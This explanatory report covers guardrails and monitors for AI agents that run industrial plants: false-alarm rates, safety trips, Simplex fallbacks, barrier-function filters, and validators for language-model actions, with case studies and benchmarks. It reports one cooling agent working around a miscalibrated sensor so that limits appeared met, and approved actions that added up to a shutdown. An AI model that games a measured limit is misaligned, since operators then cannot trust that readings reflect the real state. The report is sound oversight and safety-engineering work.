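Even an excellent monitor gives mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose one hour in 10,000 is faulty, and the monitor raises an alarm in 99% of faulty hours and 1% of healthy ones. Over a million hours, it would raise about 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones.

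| | Hours | Hours with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 99 |
| Healthy | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, or about one in a hundred. A single unit that runs all year would have a false alarm about every four days and a real fault about every 14 months. After 50 false alarms, an operator has good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

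Even if the monitor caught every fault, about 99% of its alarms would still be false. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm would achieve that if each had the rates above and their errors were independent. Together they would catch 98% of faults, and 49% of their alarms would be true. Two monitors that read the same thermometer would tend to be wrong at the same time, so the second would add little.

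In a plant where one run in a thousand failed, Dubey's results suggest that the learned monitor would raise about 300 false alarms for every true one. The fixed checks look far better, with no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, but by the rule of three their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but real warnings then come later. In the cumulative-sum test, h sets how much evidence is needed. Engineers measure its effect by the average run length, which SAS, a maker of statistics software, defines as the expected number of samples before the chart signals a problem. This should be long when the process is normal and short after a shift. The table applies David Siegmund's standard approximation to the exchanger, with one reading a minute and a rise of 1 °C. Its last column assumes that one engineer has 450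 similar loops.

| h | Average time between false alarms on one loop | Average time to detect the rise | False alarms a day across 450 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 hours | 6 minutes | 5,500 |
| 5 | 16 hours | 10 minutes | 690 |
| 8 | 13 days | 16 minutes | 34 |
| 10 | 98 days | 20 minutes | 5 |

The setting that caught the wax in six readings would produce more false alarms than the engineer could handle if every loop used it. Raising the setting from 5 to 10 makes false alarms about 150 times rarer and only doubles the detection delay. These figures assume that the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next. In real processes, a warm minute tends to follow another warm minute, which makes false alarms more frequent.

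For a runaway, the delay is shorter than the table suggests, because a growing deviation raises the sum faster. If the deviation starts at 1 °C and grows by 10% a minute, a threshold of 5 gives an alarm at the seventh reading, when the deviation is 1.8 °C, and a threshold of 10 gives one at the tenth, when it is 2.4 °C. Where people have at least 20 minutes to act, it is worth waiting three more minutes for an alarm they are likely to believe.

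### From alarm to action

When an agent works only with software, a program can respond to an alarm by undoing the work and trying again. Dubey did this with runs that had gone wrong and told the agent which check had failed. The agent then succeeded in 45% of cases, compared with 16% for a plain retry. Retrying did not help agents caught in loops, because a broken tool gave the same result each time, but the alarm ended those runs after 10 steps instead of 30. Nobody can undo the overheating of a vessel, so in a plant the alarm usually has to reach a person. That can fail even when the detection works, as it did in the chlorine accident in Brühl.

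The pool belonged to the Hotel Ling Bao at the Phantasialand theme park. Marschner (2026) writes in *15 Verletzte nach Microsoft-Störung im Phantasialand* that the dosing system reported abnormal chlorine levels only by email. Email was down on 13 November, and nobody knew anything was wrong until guests had trouble breathing, according to Sharma (2026) in *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage turned a hotel pool fault*. About 40 emergency workers came to the hotel. Most of the fifteen affected guests had irritated airways, and one stayed in hospital for observation. The hotel replaced the water and later reopened the pool.

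It is still unknown whether the pool had a local alarm or an automatic cut-off, so Howard warns against trying to reconstruct the installation from the news. It is also unclear whether feedback played any part. A chlorine probe that read too low could have kept the system dosing, but the system evidently detected the excess, so at least one sensor was working. No report says that AI was involved in the dosing, and Microsoft described its outage as unrelated to "cyber or AI / agents".

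The email outage had begun the evening before, so the warning path was already not working when the dosing failed. Staff may well have known that email was down but forgotten that the chlorine warnings depended on it. It would help if the monitor sent an hourly "all well" message to an on-site device that sounds an alarm when a message fails to arrive, so that staff learn the warning path is broken. The device has to be independent of the email service.

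Industrial plants that move monitoring to the cloud can develop the same dependency. Utzke (2026) warns in *Last Week's Email Outage Exposes A Dangerous Weakness In Enterprise-Cloud Infrastructure* that a similar failure could suddenly leave operators of cloud-hosted systems unable to see or control their equipment.

Even if an alarm message arrives, the person on duty may not read it. A plant can require them to acknowledge the alarm and, if they don't do so within a few minutes, alert a second person by another route. Each handover uses up part of the process safety time, so the last step should be an automatic cut-off that needs no reply.

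## Which guardrails can stop or contain a runaway?

An automatic cut-off is one kind of *guardrail*, a mechanism that limits, blocks or replaces an agent's actions. Other guardrails hand the process to a simpler controller, trim the agent's requests, or cap how much the agent can do in a given time. Each design's guarantee depends on assumptions that a runaway can break.

### Trips that do not depend on the agent

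An interlock can be as simple as a float switch that stops a pump. Where a failure could kill someone, process plants use a *safety instrumented system*, a separate layer of protection that backs up the control system and the operators. Engineers call it a *trip* when this system forces the process into a safe state. The main standard for these systems in the process industries is IEC 61511. Its parent standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic safety equipment in general.

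The standards grade trips by how often they may fail when needed. Purdue University's training slides, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, give the range for each safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 trip fails 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, a SIL 2 trip 0.1% to 1%, and a SIL 3 trip 0.01% to 0.1%. These rates hold only as long as someone keeps testing the equipment.

To estimate the risk that remains, engineers multiply. Suppose a process has a dangerous upset 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the trip fails 1 time in 100. An accident needs all three, so the rate is

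0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year,

or one in 10,000 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If an agent causes the upset and also supplies the reading that triggers the alarm, perhaps because it replaces suspect measurements with calculated ones, the same error can start the upset and keep the alarm from sounding. The alarm then can't be counted as a layer, and the rate becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, ten times higher. Process Improvement Institute (2020) requires that no single failure can disable two layers and that whatever starts the upset can't disable any of them. This includes failures of shared parts, even the small valve that connects a gauge to a vessel.

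The Purdue slides give a similar example. A pressure controller on a distillation column fails once in ten years, the calculation doesn't count on the operator's response, and a relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The result is one explosion in 1,000 years, against a target of one in 100,000 years. To meet the target, the plant needs a trip that fails no more than 1 time in 100. The proposed trip uses three pressure sensors, any two of which can trigger it, and two valves, either of which can cut off the heat on its own.

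The rate of 0.1 upsets a year is a convention for ordinary control loops. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, thinks it is usually on the high side, since it would mean a dangerous failure every couple of weeks at a site with 200 loops. No comparable figure exists for agents, but an agent's error rate matters even with a good trip. If an agent caused an upset every year instead of every ten years, the trip alone would leave an accident rate of 0.01 a year, or one in a century.

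Beedle also argues that engineers can take independence too far. If two loops run on separate electronic cards in the same control system, a single fault is very unlikely to disable both, and refusing to credit the second loop can make a company pay for protection it doesn't need. That argument is weaker if one agent commands both loops, because an agent that misjudges the state of the process could misuse both.

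### Handing over to a simpler controller

A trip usually stops production, even when a simpler controller could have kept the process running. The *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha, includes such a controller. The agent normally runs the process, but a decision module can switch control between the agent and a *fallback controller*, which is simpler and better understood. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

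The decision module must switch to the fallback controller while the process is in a *recoverable state*, one from which the fallback controller can keep it within its limits from then on. If the process starts in a recoverable state and the module always switches in time, the process never crosses a limit, whatever the agent does.

Suppose a tank overflows at 10 m, and its level can rise by at most 0.2 m a minute. The fallback controller only closes the inlet valve. Closing takes five minutes, and the level can rise another 0.5 m as the flow tapers off, so the fallback can prevent an overflow from any level up to 9.5 m. If the decision module checks once a minute, the level can rise 0.2 m before the next check, so the module has to switch to the fallback at 9.3 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this kind of margin, which designers calculate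 from the fastest possible change and the time between checks.

Below 9.3 m, the agent can take any action, and nobody needs to understand how it makes decisions. The guarantee depends on the level sensor and valve working and on the level rising no faster than 0.2 m a minute. If the plant later installs a pump that doubles the inflow, the level could rise 0.4 m between checks and another 1 m while the valve closes. The module would then have to switch at 8.6 m, because the old setting would let the tank overflow.

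The fallback controller doesn't have to match the agent's performance, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. It can waste steam or make less product for a few hours as long as it keeps the process within limits. This makes it much easier to test than the agent.

Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the fallback in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires proof that the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic work, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback. A fallback can be as simple as the set roll and pull-up that one aircraft system uses to prevent collisions with the ground. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace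 an advance proof. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. This approach could suit a plant whose old controller works well but is hard to analyse.

The main drawback is that the agent loses freedom. If engineers could prove recovery only from levels up to 8 m, the agent could not use the space above that, even though the valve could save the tank at 9.5 m. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this loss for mobile robots with a system that chooses among several fallback controllers as conditions change. The system stayed safe when they injected faults.

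### Trimming the agent's requests

Simplex either leaves the agent in charge or removes it. An *action filter* keeps the agent running and changes only the requests that go too far. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, written h, which is positive while the process is within its limits and zero at the limit. For the tank, h can be the distance between the level and 10 m. At each step, the filter allows only actions that satisfy

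h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

where γ, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, is the share of the remaining margin that the agent may use up in one step.

Suppose the level is 8 m and the margin h is 2 m. With γ set to 0.5, at least half the margin must remain after the next step, so h may not fall below 1 m. The agent requests an inflow that would raise the level by 1.6 m over the next ten minutes, to 9.6 m, leaving a margin of only 0.4 m. The filter replaces the request with the closest permitted action, a rise of 1 m.

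The table shows what happens if the agent requests another 1.6 m at every step. In this simplified example, the valve responds at once.

| γ | Level after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.40 m | 8.72 m | 8.98 m | 9.18 m |
| 0.5 | 9.00 m | 9.50 m | 9.75 m | 9.88 m |
| 1 | 9.60 m | 10.00 m | 10.00 m | 10.00 m |

With γ below 1, the level approaches 10 m without reaching it. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves this by showing that after k steps, the margin is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times the starting margin, a product that can never be negative. An agent caught in a reinforcing loop can request more at every step, but the filter allows less each time.

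This guarantee requires that some permitted action always exists. The tank meets that condition if the filter can always close the only inlet. Suppose a second stream, which the filter doesn't control, adds 0.3 m per step. At 9.5 m, with γ at 0.5, the level may rise by only 0.25 m, so it would break the rule even with the inlet closed. The designer would need a different h that accounts for the second stream. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) calls the difficulty of constructing a valid function a well-known drawback. Constructing one for a tank takes one subtraction, but it is harder for a reactor because temperature, pressure and composition all affect one another.

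*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) notes that an ordinary filter also makes the smallest change it can now, regardless of the changes it will have to make later. In the middle row of the table, the filter cuts the request by 0.6 m, then 1.1 m, then 1.35 m. A larger first cut would have left more margin for unexpected events.

### Limits that need no model

Some guardrails work without predicting what the process will do. Suppose the water valve on the waxy heat exchanger starts at 40% open and the agent keeps opening it. With a *rate limit* of one percentage point a minute, the valve takes an hour to open fully, which gives an operator who needs 20 or 30 minutes enough time to respond, but it still opens fully if nobody responds.

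An *action budget* caps how much the agent can do in total. If the agent may open the valve by only 15 percentage points before an operator must approve more, the valve stops at 55%, however long the operator takes. The redesigned MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX has a budget of one nose-down push for each high reading.

A *circuit breaker* disconnects the agent after a set number of failures and keeps it disconnected until someone resets it. If a breaker had stopped the accounting agent after five failed corrections, the bill would have been about $17 instead of $50,000.

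These limits guarantee how far or how fast an agent can move something, but setting them safely requires knowing how much movement is harmless. They also restrict good responses. If much hotter oil arrives suddenly, a valve that can open by only one point a minute can't keep up, and delayed corrections can make a loop oscillate. Designers can let the agent move faster in the safe direction, but they have to know which direction that is. Adding water is safe with ordinary oil but blocks the tubes with waxy oil.

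If several agents share equipment, the budget should be set for the valve rather than for each agent. Otherwise, two agents could each open the valve by 15 points without exceeding their budgets.

*Staged authority* applies similar limits over a longer period. An agent starts by giving advice, then acts within a narrow range that widens as its record improves. This keeps the agent from having full control while its users know least about it, but it doesn't stop a runaway by itself.

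### Google's cooling systems

Google's data centres were an early example of several guardrails in one system. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) announced the result that made AI cooling well known. At that stage the software made recommendations, which operators found laborious to carry out, so Google let the software control the cooling directly. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) describe how this worked.

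Every five minutes, the system sent readings from thousands of sensors to the cloud, where neural networks predicted the effects of possible actions. The software discarded any action whose predicted effects were too uncertain and checked the rest against limits that the operators had set. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen action against a second list of limits. If the AI broke a limit, the system automatically moved to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also switch from AI control back to the site's ordinary rules at any time.

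This combines a filter with a fallback much like Simplex's, although Gamble and Gao do not describe a proof that the fallback could recover from every state in which it might take over. They report that energy efficiency improved by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months. These are Google's own figures from eight years ago. Google gave up some savings for safety by keeping the AI within a narrow operating range.

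*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project that shows the difficulties more clearly. Working with Trane, which supplies building control systems, the team used a successor to the data-centre software to run the cooling plants at a university and at a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. The software had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measurements such as water temperature.

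The software could guarantee the limits on its actions by discarding any option that broke one. It could only predict whether an action would push a measurement past its limit, so those limits were only as reliable as its predictions. It ran ten neural networks and left a wider margin when they disagreed. This helps where their predictions are uncertain, but the networks could all make the same error if they were trained on data from the same faulty sensor.

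Sometimes the limits conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. When that happened, or when the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, Trane's rule-based controller took over. Only a person at Trane could return control to the agent, by flipping a switch. Another rule kept the chillers, which cool the water, from turning on and off more than once every two hours.

Over three months at each of two sites, the agent used 9% and 13% less energy than Trane's controller. The comparison was fairer than most because the two controllers ran on alternate days, in similar weather, and Trane had tuned its controller beforehand. However, the developers carried out the comparison themselves.

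The agent also learned to work around a badly calibrated sensor. A thermometer in a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The agent set the chiller to 47 °F, and the main thermometer then showed 45 °F. This saved energy if the main thermometer was right, but otherwise the water would have been 2 °F too warm even though every limit appeared to be met. Recalibrating a sensor could also make such a correction wrong until the agent learned from new data.

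Jim Gao, who worked on the data-centre system, now runs Phaidra, which sells AI for data centres. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists 2026 projects with the data-centre companies CoreWeave, Applied Digital and Aligned. These projects suggest that customers see commercial value in the idea, but vendor announcements are not independent evidence of safety or savings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve.

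### Yokogawa's chemical plant

Yokogawa (2022) says engineers compared the model with past operating data, including what it did when problems occurred, and then with live data before the agent took over the two valves on the distillation column at ENEOS Materials. They also planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned. According to Yokogawa (2023), ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023 after a field test of almost a year.

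The agent keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target, and the staff hope to narrow that to about 2%. They are building a new model and told Yokogawa that they could immediately return to the current one if the new one didn't work. Keeping the old version available is a simple guardrail against a bad update, as long as the old version still suits the plant.

If both models failed, operators would have to adjust the two valves by hand again. This fallback is weaker than the one in Google's data centres because the operators now rarely practise manual control.

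At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, Yokogawa's agents gained control of the gas-cleaning process in three phases. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial results, but a detailed evaluation was still under way when it was published.

| Site | What takes over from the agent | Reported result | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
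| Google's data centres (2018) | The site's ordinary control rules | About 30% better cooling efficiency | Google and its AI lab, DeepMind |
| University and commercial complex (2022) | Trane's rule-based controller | 9% and 13% less energy | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
| ENEOS Materials (since 2022) | Operators, using the ordinary control system | 40% less steam than manual control | Yokogawa and its customer |
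| Fadhili gas plant (2025) | Not stated | 10–15% less steam and amine (a cleaning chemical), about 5% less power | Yokogawa and its customer |

The figures in the table all measure efficiency, not how well the guardrails work, and all come from companies that built, sold or bought the systems. Control Global reports that the ENEOS model has run for more than four years without model-related problems, but that could mean the guardrails are good or that they have hardly been needed. It would be more useful to know how often each guardrail was triggered and what happened when engineers deliberately gave the agent bad readings.

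### Wrong readings and wrong models

A filter can approve a dangerous action if it has wrong information about the process. Suppose the tank's filter receives the level one step late. The tank is at 8 m, and the filter allows a rise of 1 m. At the next step the level is 9 m, but the filter still reads 8 m and allows another metre, which fills the tank. The filter then reads 9 m and allows another 0.5 m, so the tank overflows even though the filter followed its rule at every step. As with late deliveries in a supply chain, the remedy is to count what has already been approved. The filter has to add to its last reading any approved inflow that the reading doesn't yet include.

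Designers can allow for a model that is slightly wrong. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) shows how to bound the effect of the error. In the tank example, the level can pass the limit by at most the error per step divided by γ. If the prediction can be off by 0.1 m and γ is 0.5, the level could reach 10.2 m, so the designer should set the filter's limit to 9.8 m instead of 10 m. Lowering γ to 0.2, a more cautious setting, raises the possible overshoot to 0.5 m because it also lets the level return more slowly once it has passed the limit.

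Such a margin doesn't protect against a stuck sensor or a jammed valve. For those failures, the plant needs another layer that doesn't share the filter's sensor or model, such as a float switch that shuts a separate valve. A second copy of the filter would not help much. *GURU* reports, citing experience from nuclear plants, that digital safety equipment fails together mainly because identical copies share the same software faults, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

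### Guardrails that fight the agent

A guardrail and an agent can also form a feedback loop. Suppose the tank's decision module hands control to the fallback at 9.3 m and returns it to the agent as soon as the level drops below that. The agent, still working to raise the level, immediately reopens the inlet. Control could switch between the two every minute and wear out the valve. Engineers call this rapid switching *chattering*, and Jäger and colleagues list it as a drawback of filters as well. In the AWS outage, health checks caused similar switching on a much larger scale by repeatedly removing and restoring working equipment.

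The usual remedy is to set the return point well below the switching point, for example at 8 m. If the fallback takes 20 minutes to bring the level down that far and the agent takes 10 minutes to fill the tank again, control changes hands twice every half hour instead of every minute. But the agent still raises the level and the fallback still has to lower it. A circuit breaker can stop this cycle by keeping the agent off after, say, the third takeover in two hours, until someone has found the cause. Trane's manual switch is stricter because it requires a person to act after the first takeover.

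A filter can also mislead the agent about its own actions. Suppose a filter holds the exchanger's water valve at 60%, but the agent's inputs don't show this. Because the oil isn't getting any cooler, the agent raises its request to 70%, then 80%, then 100%. When the filter releases the valve, the valve jumps to 100%. Ordinary controllers have a similar problem, which engineers call *windup*. The agent should receive the valve's actual position and a signal whenever the filter changes a request. Its training data should also record the valve's actual position, not the requested one. Otherwise, the next version could learn that opening the valve to 100% cools the oil no more than opening it to 60%.

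### When stopping causes harm

A trip is useful only if the state it leads to is safe. In the Iberian blackout, each disconnection protected one plant but raised the voltage for the rest. A stopped robotaxi can block a fire engine. Even when a stopped process is safe, somebody has to start it again.

Beedle's worked example of a vessel that could overfill and burst can be used to estimate the risk of a restart. The level controller fails 0.1 times a year. Operators start up the vessel twice a year and make a dangerous error in 1 start-up out of 10, or 0.2 times a year. After allowing for the other protection and for whether anyone is nearby, Beedle calculates 0.0001 fatal accidents a year from controller failures and 0.00002 from start-up errors, before counting the trip being designed.

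Suppose an oversensitive guardrail shuts the vessel down four more times a year. At the same error rate, the extra start-ups add 0.00004 fatal accidents a year, which raises the total by a third. The guardrail is worthwhile only if it prevents more fatal accidents than that. An error during start-up adds less risk than a controller failure because the alarm and a pressure controller still work, even though the operator is always standing next to the vessel.

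These costs are a reason to prevent false trips, but a plant must still trip when there is real danger, as the failure to shut down at Milford Haven showed. The Purdue design reduces false trips by voting, so the plant shuts down only when at least two of three sensors detect a problem. If each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong at once only about 0.03% of the time. A single faulty sensor can therefore neither stop the plant nor prevent a necessary trip.

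Designers can also put milder responses first. For the exchanger, the first response might be to freeze the valve, the second to hand it to a PID controller, and the last to stop the flow of hot oil. Freezing the valve suits a runaway driven by the agent's own moves, as with the waxy oil, but not a sudden surge of hotter oil, because the valve would then need to move. When many machines share a guardrail, someone also has to check what happens if it stops them all at once.

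### A fallback that nobody uses

A fallback controller can sit idle for years while the plant around it changes. A valve may stick, or a new pump may make the controller's settings wrong, and nobody will notice until the agent fails. If the fallback is a person, their unused skills also fade unnoticed.

Regular use reveals such faults when they can do no harm. Beedle describes a pressure controller that analysts would normally assume fails 1 time in 10 when needed. If operators use it every six weeks to vent the vessel, a fault can stay hidden for six weeks at most. With 0.1 faults a year, the chance that it is broken when needed is no more than about 0.1 × 6/52, or roughly 1%, which is about a tenth of the usual assumption and comes at no extra cost.

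Luo and colleagues ran Trane's controller every other day to compare energy use, which also confirmed that it still worked. A plant could run its fallback controller much less often. One day a month would give up about 3% of the agent's savings, and a hidden fault in the fallback would go unnoticed for a month at most. At ENEOS, operators could also use that day to practice with the two valves.

A routine changeover on a quiet day is still easier than a real one, in which the fallback takes over a process that the agent has already pushed off course. Plants can rehearse the harder case on a simulator, starting from the worst state in which the guardrail would hand over control. For the tank, a rehearsal would start with the inlet fully open and the level at 9.5 m, the highest it could reach before the decision module's next check. If the valve took seven minutes to close instead of five,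 the level would rise by 0.7 m instead of 0.5 m and the tank would overflow. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that plants update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover how an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

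## Can a language-model agent's plant actions be checked before they are carried out?

The guardrails described so far stop or limit an agent, but operators usually still have to work out how to keep a faulty plant running. Several research groups want language models to help with this. A model may name a pump that doesn't exist or propose cooling that the plant can't supply, so these researchers don't let it command equipment directly. The model proposes an action, and a program called a *validator* checks it against rules or a simulation and decides whether the plant carries it out. The simulation is usually a *digital twin*, which models a particular plant and is updated with its measurements.

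### One fault through the cycle

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, describe the full design and test it on a simulated tank in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. Three PID controllers hold the tank's temperature, level and inlet flow. One of the test faults is fouling, in which heat passes less and less easily from the tank to the cooling water, much as in the dirty heat exchanger. The fault goes through these steps:

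1. **Detection.** The cooling valve opens further and further, but the temperature keeps rising. A conventional monitoring program compares the readings with statistics from normal operation and reports the fault.
2. **Planning.** A language model receives the fault and an extract from a database that describes how the plant's equipment, controls and operating states are connected. It chooses a state to aim for.
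3. **Proposal.** In a further call, a language model suggests new setpoints for temperature, level and inlet flow.
4. **Simulation.** The digital twin applies those setpoints with the fault present and calculates what would happen.
5. **Validation.** A program checks the result against fixed criteria, such as interlocks, operating limits and recovery time. It approves the proposal or returns it with reasons.
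6. **Retry or fallback.** The reasons go into the next prompt. If the model reaches the limit of five retries without an approved proposal, a fixed fallback policy takes over.

In the run the paper illustrates, the approved action lowered the inlet flow. With less material reacting, the tank produced less heat, which the weakened cooling could remove, but the plant also made less product. The temperature controller could not have made this change, because its only response to a hot tank is to open the cooling valve.

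An engineer could have written a rule that cuts the inlet flow once the cooling valve is fully open. The argument for a language model is therefore strongest for faults nobody wrote a rule for. Vyas and colleagues say in their tutorial on fault-tolerant control that the design is unsuitable if existing rules cover the problem, if the possible faults are few, or if the plant must react within milliseconds.

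### Success rates and retries

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested an earlier version in two parts. In one, models had to find a route from a faulty state to a normal one through randomly generated maps of 4 to 25 plant states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always found a valid route within five retries. A small Llama model succeeded on 25% of the largest maps at the first attempt and on 30% after retries. The prompts told the models to avoid routes that the validator had rejected, but most retries produced a rejected route again. The test shows whether a model can follow a plant's rules. It does not show whether a plant needs a language model, because an ordinary search program would solve these maps at once.

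The other part used real equipment, two small laboratory heaters with a fan cooling one of them. The model had to hold their average temperature steady by setting the power for 30 seconds at a time. GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller. The models also predicted the effects of their actions poorly. In one comparison, the true temperature barely changed over 30 seconds, but a model's estimate was 3.3 degrees too high. A validator that relied on the model's predictions would have had the same error.

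*From Detection to Action* ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models. Besides the reactor, it simulated a mixing unit with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. The table shows how many runs ended with an approved action from the model.

| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | Pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
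| Mixing unit | Clogged pipe | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing unit | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Fouling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

GPT-4.1 mini needed no retries on the mixing unit and about two per run for the stuck cooling valve. GPT-4o mini never left out a pump or valve that it needed, but it sometimes added an unnecessary one. With the weakened pump, it correctly chose the bypass route but then also switched on the main pump. With the faulty sensor, it took the bypass although the normal route was still usable.

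A run counted as a failure if the fallback took over, so the failures in the reactor rows don't mean that the plant became unsafe. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because the monitoring program identified the fault for the models, which operators often find the hardest part. Newer models would probably do better on the same faults.

### Rule checks and simulations

Vyas and colleagues compare two kinds of validator in their tutorial but give no performance figures. A *symbolic validator* checks the agent's proposed action against a description of the plant, for example by confirming that the equipment exists and that the next state is reachable from the current one. This takes almost no time, so the agent can retry many times. A *simulation-based validator* runs the proposed action on the plant's digital twin, which is slower and allows only a few retries.

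Suppose the rules allow a reactor setpoint from 50 °C to 80 °C, and the agent asks for 60 °C. The request passes the rule check, but if the tank is at 70 °C and the cooling valve is already fully open, the plant can't reach 60 °C, and only a simulation would show this. However, an action may pass the simulation even though the agent has no authority to take it.

| Problem with the proposal | Rule check | Simulation |
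|---|---|---|
| It skips a required procedure or exceeds the agent's authority | Catches it if a rule covers it | Misses it |
| It asks for cooling that the plant can't supply | Misses it | Catches it |
| It relies on a false reading | Catches it only if a rule demands other evidence | Misses it if the twin uses the same reading |
| It does harm after the simulated period ends | Misses it | Misses it |
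| It responds to a fault that nobody has modelled | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |

For plants that need both a change of operating state and new setpoints, the tutorial recommends a rule check on the change of state and a simulation of the setpoints. The program must then track which stage it is in, or the model may try to fix the wrong part of its plan.

### ADMITBench

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, take rule checks further. Their starting point is that an agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still propose an unacceptable action. ADMITBench therefore scores the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. The agent has to submit a structured record of what it wants to do, the evidence, the checks it has made, its authority and how to undo the action. The record must pass five gates:

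| Gate | What it checks |
|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and refers to real parts of the plant |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant |
| T2 | The agent has recognised the relevant hazard |
| T3 | Procedures and the agent's authority allow the action |
| T4 | The predicted physical effects are acceptable |

An action that fails any gate gets no overall score, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for missing authority. Waiting, checking a reading or calling a person can be the right answer. In one test case on a distillation column, the agent lacks the authority to act, so it has to refer the problem to someone else.

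The August 2026 release of ADMITBench contains the method and two simulated plants, a reactor and a distillation column, but no results yet on how well models perform. Misra and colleagues warn that a verdict is only as good as the rules engineers have written for the plant. If those rules omit a procedure, an action that breaks it can pass every gate.

### Five validators on the same plant

In November, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) reported results from similar gates in *OperAItor*, which compared five validation methods on a simulated acetone plant in 20 scenarios with up to three faults at once. The agents also had to diagnose the faults and could make up to four proposals per decision.

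| Method | How it judges a proposal | If no proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| No validator | Accepts any command that the control interface can carry out | Does not apply |
| Language-model judge | Asks the same model to review the proposal | No new action |
| Digital twin | Simulates 30 minutes and looks for a full recovery | Takes the best partial remedy if it beats doing nothing |
| ADMIT rules | Applies gates T0 to T3 | No new action |
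| ADMIT rules and simulation | Adds a 30-minute simulation as gate T4 | No new action |

Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. With an agent running on GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B and a validator checking its actions, the plant stopped in 5 to 8. Protective interlocks, which the agents could not bypass, caused most of these stops, so the stops represent lost production rather than accidents. Under the assumed prices, the 18 stops cost $399,000, and the agents with a validator recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of that.

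The choice of validator mattered most for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. The plant stopped in 13 scenarios with no validator, 7 with the ADMIT rules and 15 with the language-model judge. The two-scenario difference between the judge and no validator could be chance. But a judge that runs on the same model is likely to make the same mistakes, and it can block a good action by wrongly rejecting the proposal.

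Rejecting every action would have been a poor policy here, because doing nothing usually led to a stop. A validator also can't prevent a stop when the fault has no remedy. In four scenarios the column's condenser lost its cooling, and no single action the researchers tried could save production. If combinations of actions would also have failed, at least four stops were unavoidable, and the best result of five was close to the minimum.

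### Approved actions that add up to a shutdown

Validators usually check one action at a time, so they can miss a feedback-loop failure that builds up over several. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) shows how this can shut down a plant. The study used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant in which recycled gas links the reactor to downstream equipment. Four model configurations supervised the plant in 156 runs of 48 simulated hours. Each proposed action had to stay within fixed limits, and most also had to pass a six-hour simulation.

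Three runs ended in a shutdown, although the validator had approved every action the plant carried out. In one, the feed composition was varying in a way the ordinary controllers could handle alone, but the model GLM-5.2 diagnosed a more serious fault and took five actions between hour 4 and hour 9.6, including a 25% cut in production. Together, these actions caused a slow swing in the liquid levels, which emptied a vessel and triggered its interlock at hour 16.5. A six-hour simulation of the last action would have ended at about hour 15.6, nearly an hour before the shutdown.

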